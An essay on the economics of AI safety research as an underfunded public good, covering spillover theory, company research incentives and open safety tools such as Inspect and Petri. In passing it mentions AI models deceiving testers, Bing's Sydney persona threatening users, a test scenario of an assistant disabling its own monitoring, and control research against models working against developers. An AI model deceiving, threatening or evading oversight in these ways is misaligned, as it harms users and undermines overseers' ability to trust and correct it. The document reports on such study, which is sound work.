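# AI safety research as an underprovided public good, and proposals to subsidise it

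## Why would a market produce too little research?

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and tends to do), interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its outputs) and safeguards that make misuse harder. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do much of this work themselves. Foundations and governments also fund it in universities, non-profit institutes and public laboratories.

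Much of the benefit of AI safety research goes to people who did not pay for it. If one company finds a better way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers and publishes the method, every other company can adopt it and the public is a little safer, but the company that paid the researchers gets only part of the benefit. Economists have studied this pattern in science and industry since the late 1950s, and most conclude that private firms left to themselves will do too little research. That conclusion is the main argument for subsidising AI safety research.

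### Rival and excludable goods

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, as with bread or office space. It is excludable if its owner can keep people who do not pay from using it. A public good is neither rival nor excludable. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply this scheme to goods that cross borders. They class a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as public goods. Ocean fish are a common good because they are rival but hard to exclude people from. An oil reserve is a private good because it is both rival and excludable. Satellite networks and academic journals are club goods because many people can use them at once but access can be restricted.

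Safety research can sit in more than one box of that grid. Take a method for training a model to refuse requests for help with making a nerve agent. Once its inventors publish it, anyone can use it and no one's use wears it out, so it is a public good. If they patent it or keep it secret, it is still non-rival, and copying it would still cost almost nothing, but now it is excludable. If six companies agree to circulate it among themselves, it is a club good for those six. (Strictly, the secret method falls in the same box: it is a club with one member.)

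Unlike the method, the time of the researchers who devised it is a private good. Someone who spends a week on one company's model cannot spend that week on another's, so the time is rival, and an employer can keep everyone else from using it. Producing the public good therefore requires buying private goods, mostly skilled labour and computing. The cost is the same whether one developer uses the result or fifty do.

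### Nelson and Arrow on who will pay

Two papers by economists connected with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, still shape how the profession discusses why a market would produce too little research. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow's paper followed in 1962.

In Nelson's argument, a firm considering a project compares the cost with its own gain. Society's gain is larger whenever other people use the result. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. A spillover is the benefit that one organisation's research gives to others who did not pay for it, and appropriability is the share of the research's value that the paying organisation can capture. Where appropriability is low, some projects that are well worth doing for society as a whole would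 lose money for the firm, so it sensibly turns them down.

This problem is worst for basic research. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) still stood by most of what he had written nearly fifty years earlier. He wrote in the abstract that basic research is valuable because it makes later inventions possible, and that the range of those inventions is unpredictable but often large. Few of them are likely to fall in the sponsor's own line of business.

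Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why perfect competition would not direct the right amount of money to invention. Research is risky, its findings are hard to own, and they show increasing returns in use, since a finding costs the same to make whether one factory uses it or a thousand do.

He thought the risk was partly manageable. A firm that could insure itself against failed projects would take on more of them, but it would also have less incentive to succeed, because an insurer cannot easily tell bad luck from lack of effort. Large companies partly solve this by running many small projects at once, so that the successes make up for the failures.

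Knowledge is hard to own. A buyer cannot judge what a firm's discovery is worth without knowing it, and once he knows it he has no need to pay. The seller also cannot count on a second sale, since the first buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost. Patents help only somewhat. Arrow gives the example of a metal that turns out, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. Under a perfect patent, the discoverer would collect a fee on every use of the metal that relied on this property, from any later inventor whom the discovery prompted to test related metals, and from everyone who benefited from those findings in turn. Real patent law covers far less. Knowledge also spreads through use and when employees change jobs.

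Even a perfect patent would be inefficient. Passing on information costs almost nothing, so the efficient price is zero, and any higher price turns away people who could have used it. But a price of zero gives nobody a financial reason to do the research. Arrow concluded that the best allocation of resources to research would need funding from government or "some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria". He was much less sure how such a funder should decide how much to spend, and suggested that it could at best estimate future returns from past ones.

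A market can produce too little research even when nobody copies inventions without paying. Arrow analysed a case in which an inventor charges royalties to a competitive industry and every firm using the invention pays. The inventor captures the full benefit of an invention that cuts costs modestly. A drastic improvement also lowers prices, so consumers keep part of the gain. The inventor's reward therefore falls short of the full benefit for the most valuable inventions.

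A zero price is efficient only if wider use does no harm, and Blomquist and colleagues point out that some AI safety work also advances what models can do. Publishing that work spreads capabilities that governments may want to contain. Nelson later came to doubt his own framework in two places. He had assumed that nobody could patent basic scientific findings, but courts have allowed such patents, and their holders have used them to keep competing researchers out of a field. He also came to think it one-sided to explain universities and public laboratories only as remedies for market failure, because they have their own norms and ways of working. Evidence that companies underinvest does not show which institution would do the research well.

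### Estimates of the gap

Theory alone does not determine the size of the shortfall. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) tried to measure it using data on listed American companies from the early 1980s to 2001. One firm's research gives useful knowledge to firms that work with similar technology, but it takes customers from firms that sell similar products. To separate these effects, the study measured how close each pair of firms was in technology, based on the fields in which they held patents, and in the market, based on the industries in which they made their sales. Firms in the same field may also raise their research budgets together simply because demand has risen, so the study relied on changes in federal and state tax breaks for research, which alter the cost of research from outside the firm. It found that the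 gross social return to research and development (R&D) was at least twice the private return.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) repeated the earlier study's analysis in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, using data to 2015 and 1,985 firms instead of 705. They estimated the social return to an extra dollar of R&D at 57.7 per cent and the private return at 13.6 per cent, a ratio of about four to one. The same calculation on the earlier study's results gives 55.0 and 20.7 per cent.

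The newer figures are based on the median ratio of a firm's annual output to its accumulated stock of R&D, which was 2.345. A 1 per cent rise in that stock raised the firm's own output by 0.015 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in the R&D of its technological neighbours raised it by 0.231 per cent. The social return includes both effects: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 0.577. The private return leaves out the 0.231, which goes to other firms, and adds 0.043 for business that the firm takes from its rivals: 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 0.136. By these estimates, about three-quarters of what a firm earns from its R&D comes at the expense of competitors.

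If the business-stealing effect were large enough to outweigh the spillovers, firms would do too much research, in a kind of arms race. Lucking and colleagues found that spillovers were the larger effect in American industry as a whole, but their average covers every kind of R&D, and a market can overinvest in one kind while neglecting another. They also calculated returns by assuming that all firms are alike in size and in their links to one another. *Why the Private Sector Underinvests in Innovation*, an economics textbook page from Lumen Learning, gives a rougher estimate that inventors receive between a third and a half of the benefits.

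None of these estimates concerns AI safety. They measure returns in output, and preventing an accident adds little to anyone's recorded sales. They are good evidence that companies commonly capture well under half of the value of their research, but weak evidence about how much of the value of safety research a developer captures.

### Five developers and one pool of research

A made-up example shows how the shortfall arises. Suppose five developers share a pool of G units of published safety research, and each unit costs 1. Each developer gains 4 ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm rises more and more slowly as G grows, so going from 10 units to 20 is worth as much as going from 20 to 40. Each developer's marginal benefit, the gain per unit from a little more research, is 4/G.

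A developer deciding alone will pay for more research as long as its own marginal benefit, 4/G, exceeds the cost of 1. The two are equal at G = 4, and beyond that point no developer will add to the pool, regardless of who paid for the existing research. The five together supply 4 units, the same amount one of them would supply if the others did not exist. They might split the cost at 0.8 each, or one might pay for all of it while the other four free ride, meaning they use the research without contributing to its cost.

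When the total amount of research, G, is 5, a little more is worth 4/5 per unit to each of the five developers, or 4 to the group, and costs 1 per unit. If the developers decided together, they would keep buying research until their combined benefit from another unit, 20/G, equalled its cost of 1, which happens at G = 20. If the public also gains 30 ln G, the combined benefit of another unit is 50/G and the best amount is 50.

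The efficient amount of a public good is the amount at which everyone's marginal benefits add up to the marginal cost. Economists call this the Samuelson condition, after Paul Samuelson, who set it out in the 1950s. The benefits are added together because one unit serves everybody, whereas a buyer of bread compares the price with only his own benefit, since nobody else can eat the loaf.

Adding developers makes the shortfall worse. With ten developers, the best total, still counting the public's benefit, rises to 70, while the amount they supply separately stays at 4. A single developer with a larger stake would increase the supply. If one of the five gained 10 ln G, it would pay for 10 units and the others would pay nothing. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member has enough reason to provide the good regardless of what the others do. Blomquist and colleagues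 suggest that powerful states might be such members in the case of AI safety.

In the example, the best total is 50 units, where a developer's own marginal benefit is 4/50, or 0.08. It will keep paying until the pool reaches 50 units only if its share of the cost is 0.08, so a funder has to cover the other 92 per cent. When developers capture so little of the benefit, a subsidy looks much like paying for the research outright. The subsidy doesn't have to be precise to achieve most of the improvement, though. Total benefits minus costs, for developers and the public together, are about 65 at 4 units, 130 at 20 and 146 at 50.

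These results depend on the logarithm, which has diminishing returns. *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, 1998) presents a competing view from new growth theory, in which ideas combine with one another, so adding to the stock of knowledge can bring rising returns over time. If safety research worked this way, the loss from stopping at 4 would be greater.

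### Spillovers between developers and harm to outsiders

The five developers in the example ignore both what their research is worth to one another, which is a spillover of knowledge, and the public's gain of 30 ln G. Suppose that this public gain consists entirely of avoiding accidents that would harm people who are neither developers nor their customers. Writers on AI policy often call both omissions market failure without distinguishing them, but they require different remedies.

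If the law made developers pay for all the accident harm, in equal shares, each developer's gain from the pool would rise from 4 ln G to 10 ln G. Acting separately, they would then supply 10 units instead of 4. This is still far short of 50, because each developer's research also prevents accidents at the other four, and the developer is not paid for that benefit. If the developers instead combined their budgets under the existing law, they would supply 20. Both changes are needed to reach 50.

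| | Developers decide separately | Developers decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders bear the accident harm | 4 | 20 |
| Developers pay for the accident harm | 10 | 50 |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) similarly separates weak liability from research spillovers as causes of underinvestment. Under ideal conditions, with rational and fully informed firms, working courts and no insurance, liability leads firms to take the efficient amount of care. Trout lists distortions that prevent this in practice. One is judgment-proofness: a firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so damages beyond that sum do not affect its decisions. Another is the combination of spillovers and large upfront costs in research. He finds that this combination leaves safety research underprovided in the frontier AI industry, regardless of any weakness in liability law. Trout works at the Artificial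 Intelligence Underwriting Company and favours an insurance mandate, but the distortions he lists come from a long literature unrelated to AI.

The argument for expecting AI development to harm outsiders relies mostly on comparisons with other industries. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-commissioned survey, compared many potential harms from AI with pollution and tobacco, where society bears costs that producers do not. The report said that a developer committing alone to strict safety standards might be at a competitive disadvantage, but acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

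Markets do supply some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a theoretical market in which businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it misbehaves. They will therefore pay the provider more for a safer model, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment in safety. But this incentive reflects only the customers' own losses. If the model makes a cyberattack easier and the victim isn't a customer, the victim's losses affect the price only if a court or regulator passes them back to the customer or the provider.

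A research subsidy deals directly with spillovers because it pays for the part of the research's value that the developer cannot capture. It also makes safer methods available, but these help outsiders only as far as developers use them. Using them costs money, delays a product or lowers its performance, a burden researchers call the alignment tax. For example, if a grant pays for a good method of monitoring AI agents but the method slows the product, the developer can have it free and still leave it out, because the accidents it would prevent would harm other people. Liability and regulation affect that decision.

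A developer that had to pay for every accident it caused would have good reason to study how to prevent them, but no particular reason to share its findings with competitors.

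## Which AI safety research do companies have reason to pay for themselves?

A developer has good reason to pay for safety research that can raise its sales, lower its costs or reduce the lawsuits it faces. Only some kinds of safety research do this, so it makes sense to test the claim of underinvestment separately for each kind.

### Counting what the companies publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined papers that three leading developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. They collected papers from the companies' websites and from a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. On the server, they searched for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the three companies. They kept only technical work on making AI systems unlikely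 to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, which left 80 papers. They then put each paper in the best-fitting of eleven research areas, which they had drawn from existing agendas and conversations with experts.

| Research area | What researchers in it try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 |
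| Robustness | Keep a model from failing on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | Measure and reduce any tendency to gather power or resources | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get a model to report accurately what it has learned | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems on other principles, such as formal proofs of safe behaviour | 2 |
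| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms | Build simple models with a known fault, such as deceptiveness, to study it | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model can do even if it works against its developer | 0 |

The count leaves out the companies' unpublished work and some of their published work. For example, the search missed a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents that Google DeepMind had released, so the zero for multi-agent safety is too low.

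For this reason, Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from research in each area, regardless of what it had published. They considered reputation (with customers, the public and possible recruits), present and expected regulation, and whether the research also improves the product. They left out the personal values of founders and staff. All three companies began partly as efforts to reduce large-scale risks from AI, but which research that motive favours is unclear, and the motive may weaken as more money comes in.

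Those data are now more than two years old. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger count, covering January 2020 to March 2025. It adds Microsoft and Meta to the same three companies and compares all five with six American universities. The researchers used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety or reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. Their definition is wider than that of Delaney and colleagues because it includes bias and other problems of everyday use, so the shares in the two counts are not comparable. About 16 per cent of the companies' papers were on safety and reliability, against 12 per cent of the universities', so by this measure companies do not neglect safety research in general. As in the earlier count, the companies' work was concentrated on alignment and on testing before release.

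### Following instructions and refusing requests

Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique. People compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward those they prefer. The technique also made chatbots much more useful, because the trained model responds to the user's request instead of just continuing the text. Customers pay for that, and the developer captures a good part of the value.

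Competitors gain a great deal too. OpenAI's 2022 paper on the method had about 13,000 citations when Strauss and colleagues counted them, and OpenAI could not charge the people who built on it. Its own gain was presumably large enough to justify the work anyway, so a large benefit to others does not by itself mean that a company will leave research undone.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) quotes a complaint by Dai that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". If Dai is right, funders have little reason to support such work, because companies would do it anyway.

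Companies also have a commercial reason to pay for much refusal training. A business that deploys a chatbot for its customers does not want it to insult them or give them bad legal advice. Microsoft's reputation suffered when its Bing chatbot took on a persona called Sydney and threatened users. The commercial motive is weaker when the person at risk is not a customer, as when a user asks for help making a weapon.

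### How much safety will business customers pay for?

Nikita Tsoy worked this out for a simple market in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. Suppose that several competing travel agencies use the same provider's language model to answer their customers. If the chatbot gives wrong advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's does not. Both sides can pay for extra safety training, and they act in this order:

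1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over a fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety training to do with its own data.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each party looks ahead to the later steps, so Tsoy solves the game backwards.

He measures training by the number of examples collected for it. The provider's examples are general, so they are worth less to a travel agency than its own. If the provider collects n examples and the firm adds k, the firm has the equivalent of k + n^ρ examples of its own. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, is the transferability of the provider's work. At a transferability of 1/2, 25 examples from the provider are worth 5 of the firm's own. Accidents add b/(k + n^ρ)^β to the cost of each sale, where b is the size of the safety problem and β is how quickly training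 reduces accident costs.

At step 3, a firm adds examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. The total at which it stops doesn't depend on how much the provider has done. If that total is 8 and the provider's work is equivalent to 5 examples, the firm adds 3.

The provider's work therefore saves each firm money, and the fee lets the provider recover part of the saving. In Tsoy's version of bargaining, each firm and the provider split the firm's gain from using the model, taking the other firms' deals as given, and the provider's share is its bargaining power, φ. The industry as a whole would do best if the provider kept collecting examples until the last one cost as much as it saved all the firms combined. The provider stops sooner because it receives only part of the saving.

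Suppose there are ten firms, anyone can produce an example at a cost of 1, transferability and bargaining power are both 1/2, and the firms pay by subscription. The provider's n examples save the ten firms 10√n between them, so one more example saves them 5/√n. This equals the cost of 1 when n is 25, the best level for the industry. The provider receives only half of the saving, 2.5/√n, so it stops at 6.25 examples, a quarter of that level. In general, as long as the firms still invest on their own, the provider's investment is φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) of the industry's best level, which here is (1/2)² = 1/4.

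Now suppose that each firm wants a total of 8. The provider's 6.25 examples are worth 2.5, so every firm adds 5.5, or 55 between them. If the provider had collected 25, each firm would have added only 3, or 30 in all. The provider would have spent 18.75 more and the firms 25 less. As a group, the firms would gladly have paid for the extra examples, but each bargains alone, and only after the provider has finished its training. The underinvestment wastes 6.25 in total spending but doesn't make any chatbot less safe.

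Providers often charge per token, a small unit of text, and these fees make the shortfall worse. They raise the firm's cost for each sale, so the firm loses more than the provider gains. If the ten firms' services are halfway between unrelated and identical (0.5 on Tsoy's scale of substitutability), the provider invests about a sixth of the best level.

Competition between the firms works in the opposite direction. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes bookings from its rivals. It counts those bookings as a gain, but the industry as a whole does not gain from them. With the same ten firms, each one values a reduction in its costs four times as highly as the industry would, and if β is 1, it aims for twice the level of safety that would maximise joint profit. (Competition also squeezes profits, so adding more firms can lower what each one invests.)

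The two effects can work in opposite directions when the provider does all the safety training and the firms do none. With the same bargaining power, the provider would do more safety training than maximises the industry's profit if there were ten firms, and less if there were two.

The finding that firms invest "too much" by this standard is weaker than it sounds, because industry profit leaves out the harm that accidents do directly to consumers. Tsoy's broader measure, market welfare, adds consumers' gains from their purchases but also leaves out this harm. He includes it in an appendix, where it usually strengthens the case for safety. It can also weaken the case, because safer models increase sales and each sale may carry some harm that training can't remove.

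In Tsoy's analysis, the effect of a subsidy depends on whether the firms train their own models. If they do, making safety research cheaper for the provider leaves total safety unchanged, because the firms cut back by as much as the provider adds, but a subsidy to the firms raises it. In the ten-firm example with β at 1, halving the firms' cost raises each firm's total safety from 8 to about 11.3, even though the provider cuts its own work from 6.25 to about 1.6 because that work now saves the firms less. If the firms do no training of their own, only a subsidy to the provider makes a difference. Both subsidies cost public money, though Tsoy suggests that a tax on the companies could pay for part of a subsidy to the provider.

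Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which more training data reduces at a fairly regular rate. It excludes catastrophic risks and any flow of knowledge between rival providers, which is the spillover that matters most for shared research. Tsoy does not test any of the analysis against data.

### Safeguards against misuse

If someone uses a chatbot to plan a biological attack, almost none of the victims will have been customers of the chatbot's maker. Since mid-2025, Anthropic has used classifiers, programs that check a model's output and block anything that could help make a biological weapon. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models and cut into its profit margins. Some competitors use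 classifiers and others do not. Amodei worries that companies will drop them to save money, which he calls a "classic negative externalities problem" that no company can solve by acting alone.

The 5 per cent is a company's own figure and covers the cost of running a safeguard, not of inventing it. A subsidy looks better spent on research that makes safeguards cheaper to run than on research that makes an expensive one slightly stronger, because cheaper safeguards lower the alignment tax for every developer that adopts them. Adoption is an obstacle, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

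Companies have some private reasons to work on preventing misuse. European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased, so developers study how to make a model forget personal information, and the same research may help remove dangerous knowledge. Robustness research makes models harder to trick and opens up markets such as surgery and driving, where customers need high reliability. But attackers can learn from a paper that explains a defence, so Delaney and colleagues thought companies might be doing more robustness research than their ten papers show. A company may be right to keep such work secret, but its competitors then also have to pay to discover the same thing.

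### Evaluations

Developers have strong reasons to pay for evaluations. A good result reassures customers, and the European Union's AI Act requires tests of some general-purpose models. Testing can also improve the product, since finding the limits of what a model can do often involves giving it extra training or better tools.

A company has much less reason to pay for a strict test. It would rather write the test itself, and it may produce one that looks rigorous but is easy to pass. Hiring an outside firm only partly solves this, because a tester that wants repeat business has a reason to go easy on its client, as in financial auditing. Delaney and colleagues concluded that governments and philanthropists should support work on evaluations regardless of how much the companies spend. This case for subsidy rests on the public's lack of a tester with no stake in the result, so it would hold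 even without a shortage of research.

Companies publish little about how their products behave after release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. Only about 4 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI matched, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. After adjusting for shared authorship, the companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53. Six company papers dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion. None covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, though families had already sued the chatbot company Character.ai, claiming its bots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

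A keyword search will miss relevant work that uses other terms, such as alignment research that may reduce false answers without mentioning them in the abstract. Still, Strauss and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the gap. The records that would show bias, privacy leaks or manipulation are also evidence for anyone who sues, so a company can lose money by studying these problems in public. Academics would study them but do not have the records. A university grant would do little to change this unless the company also gave the researchers access to the records.

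### Interpretability

Customers rarely notice interpretability research, but it impresses the technical staff that companies want to hire. It may also lead to better products, since engineers find it hard to improve a system they do not understand. But as with the basic research Nelson described, nobody can predict which improvements will follow.

Regulation could make companies more or less willing to pay for research into how their models work. Several governments are considering rules that would require explanations for decisions made by AI, and a company that understood its models better than its rivals did could comply more easily. But its progress might also lead governments to adopt the rules sooner, which could discourage it from doing the research.

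Interpretability was the second-largest area in the 2024 count, although we would expect only modest corporate investment on this reasoning. Anthropic wrote most of the 19 papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its history and values may explain this better than commercial incentives do. If they are right, much of the supply depends on one company's convictions. Interpretability is also easier for outside funders to support, because universities can do much of it without the largest models.

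*Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks safety papers across the whole field, not only at companies. Interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9 per cent of these papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025, while research on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 per cent as chatbots came into wide use. The growth was in the work closest to products on sale, though a smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer papers.

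### Overseeing stronger systems, and theory

Human feedback stops working well when a model's output is too complex for people to judge. Researchers have proposed several ways around this. One model can grade another against written principles, two copies of a model can argue in front of a human judge, or developers can train a new model to imitate a person working with many copies of an older one. Companies already use AI grading, partly because it saves paying people to do it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to invest less in the other two ideas, which still needed years of work.

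A developer has some reason to fund research on how to judge an AI system's work, because it will struggle to sell a system for difficult tasks if nobody can tell whether the results are good. But the developer captures little of the value of a method that matters mainly in the worst case.

None of the company papers in the 2024 count were on control research, which aims to keep a model from doing damage even if it works against its developer. Delaney and colleagues expected this to change if outside researchers showed that the approach worked, since it might let companies use models they did not fully trust. A funder might then need to pay only until the method was shown to work.

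Studying model organisms of misalignment can carry risks for a company beyond the expense of the experiments. A developer that deliberately builds a deceptive model may frighten the public and encourage new regulation. It also creates a record that it knew about a danger, which a court could later treat as evidence of negligence. Researchers at Anthropic nevertheless pioneered the approach. In multi-agent safety, it may be impossible to tell whose system caused a harm, which weakens every company's reason to prevent it. But companies that sell AI agents need them to work with other agents, so they have some commercial interest in the subject.

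Companies have the least commercial reason to fund theory. *Whose Safety?* reports that agent foundations, which tries to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely enough to design safe systems from them, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. The 2020 share probably rests on a few dozen papers, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Delaney and colleagues put this work under safety by design and saw no near-term product in it. Lack of money is only one possible explanation for the decline. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for years a leading advocate of agent foundations, moved away from the subject because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time. A subsidy could bring back some of this research, but it would not resolve whether the work can produce significant results in time.

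### Why companies give their research away

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each received far more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities that Strauss and colleagues studied. Profit-seeking companies have therefore published a large amount of influential safety research for free, and any account of underinvestment has to allow for that.

Publishing safety research can give a company a reputation for safety, which helps it attract customers and recruits, and researchers can see from its papers whether it does interesting work. A company that develops its own evaluations can influence what regulators later ask of everyone. Publishing can also benefit the public by letting outsiders check the work.

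Outsiders do not always check AI safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person assessed all ten papers, so this is only weak evidence.

These private benefits also come mainly from results that impress people and do not help competitors much. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it gives away a commercial advantage. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research of all kinds declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, and they also point to its shift from pure research toward its Gemini products. A company can therefore have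 less reason to publish its findings as they become more valuable to others.

### What companies leave unfunded

Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and they did not expect companies' incentives to work on these areas to improve much. Strauss and colleagues would instead fund research on the effects of products already in use. They blame companies' priorities partly on commercial interests and partly on a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws attention to what a model might one day do on its own. Delaney and colleagues, who studied research on large-scale risks, found neglected areas in that research too.

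The choice between the two lists depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and counting papers cannot settle that. But both lists reflect some of the same incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. This applies both to harmful interactions between several companies' agents and to the slow effect of a flattering chatbot on a lonely user. Trout adds that managers tend to favour short-term revenue over long-term safety, and judges catastrophic risks particularly neglected.

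Companies have more reason to pay for training models to follow instructions than for strict independent testing or cheaper safeguards against misuse, although they do spend heavily on their own tests. Interpretability is harder to place because a company's commitment to it may rest on conviction rather than profit, and outsiders can't be sure how long that commitment will last or how much unpublished work it supports.

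## What open safety tools exist, and who pays to maintain them?

Researchers often need a team's software as well as its paper to repeat or build on its work. Open safety tooling is software, datasets, benchmarks and models for safety work that anyone may use for free. Companies, governments and charities have all funded some of it, but they have usually been more willing to pay for building tools than for maintaining them.

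### What the tools do

An evaluation framework is software for running tests on AI models. The best-known open one is Inspect, released in May 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. A researcher supplies a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that puts them to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the results. Inspect connects to the model, keeps the logs and can run the model's code in a sealed-off environment. A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests.

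Sharing a framework saves other organisations from building their own. Apollo Research, a British non-profit that tests models for deception, already had one, but *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that it expected Inspect to add features that "would take us months to build ourselves". The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo dropped its own framework after a three-month trial, and that METR, which measures what AI agents can do, has built its testing platform on Inspect. Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025) also lists Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok, the xAI model, among the adopters. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded 1.9 million downloads of Inspect in one month, but many were probably automated systems reinstalling the package.

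Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses AI models to test other AI models. A researcher briefly describes a situation, such as a hospital assistant that finds it can switch off its own monitoring. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the software tools while the model under test responds. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deceiving users. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit founded by JJ Allaire, who created Inspect.

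Frontier developers run private safeguard classifiers to catch dangerous requests and answers, and some have also released open versions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies content using a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language. Its licence allows almost any use, while Meta sets conditions on the use of its Llama Guard. There is little public evidence of which products rely on these models.

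Interpretability researchers share software such as SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the results. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into pieces that people may be able to understand. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have used Neuronpedia to let outsiders explore their findings.

Moderation tools help online services find and remove harmful content. The non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) launched in February 2025 with $28 million from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, and from several foundations. François wrote in *Launching ROOST* that the foundations had joined to address "a market failure around safety technology". ROOST offers Osprey, which applies a service's rules to activity as it happens, and Coop, which sends flagged content to human reviewers and reports child sexual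 abuse material to the American clearing house for such reports. It also distributes open safeguard models. ROOST bought the technology behind Coop from a start-up called Cove and credited philanthropic donors with making the purchase possible.

ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* reports that Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* reports that one adopter with tens of millions of users estimated a saving of about 95 per cent on its annual safety tooling. ROOST does not name the adopter, and the figure may not be typical. Most of this work concerns social platforms and games, although an operator of AI companions could use the same tools.

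| Type | Example | Maker | Who paid to create it | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | Inspect | AISI | UK government | MIT |
| Automated auditing | Petri | Anthropic, then Meridian Labs | Anthropic | MIT |
| Safeguard classifier | gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | OpenAI | Apache 2.0 |
| Interpretability | SAELens | Independent developers | Mostly grants and unpaid work | MIT |
| Moderation | Osprey and Coop | ROOST, from technology built at Discord and Cove | Companies, investors and foundations | Apache 2.0 |

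The MIT and Apache licences let anyone use, change and sell the software, provided they keep certain notices. Neither requires users to contribute money or work.

### Why upkeep is a separate problem

A finding about how models deceive their testers can stay useful for years without further spending, but a tool stops working when other people change the models, interfaces or software it depends on. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, describes tests that broke when a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0. Other changes left a test running but altered how it behaved, and nobody noticed.

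Differences between models can cause problems even for a new tool. Developers have different rules for the order of messages in a conversation, so Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) uses cautious settings that most developers accept. Two open models, reached through an intermediary, still often failed to call their tools correctly, which made their results hard to interpret.

Software is non-rival, but each new user may take up its maintainers' limited time by reporting a fault, asking for a feature or submitting code for review. Arcadia Impact, the London non-profit that ran Inspect Evals under contract to AISI, found that its work grew as the project attracted users and contributors. It had asked for enough money to increase its staff from 1.5 to 3 full-time equivalents. Because AISI's budget was tight and the contract now had to cover value-added tax, Arcadia expected £53,000 for September to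 November 2025, enough for 1.2 full-time equivalents. It calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most requests within its target of about three days, but expected to have fewer than 45.

Arcadia appealed for $50,000, which would bring the three-month budget to £90,000. At that rate, full staffing would cost about £360,000 a year. The tests' users included AISI itself, its American counterpart CAISI, and METR. All had good reason to want the tests to work, but each benefits from repairs that another user pays for. Some users did not trust the tests and checked them separately, so several teams did the same work.

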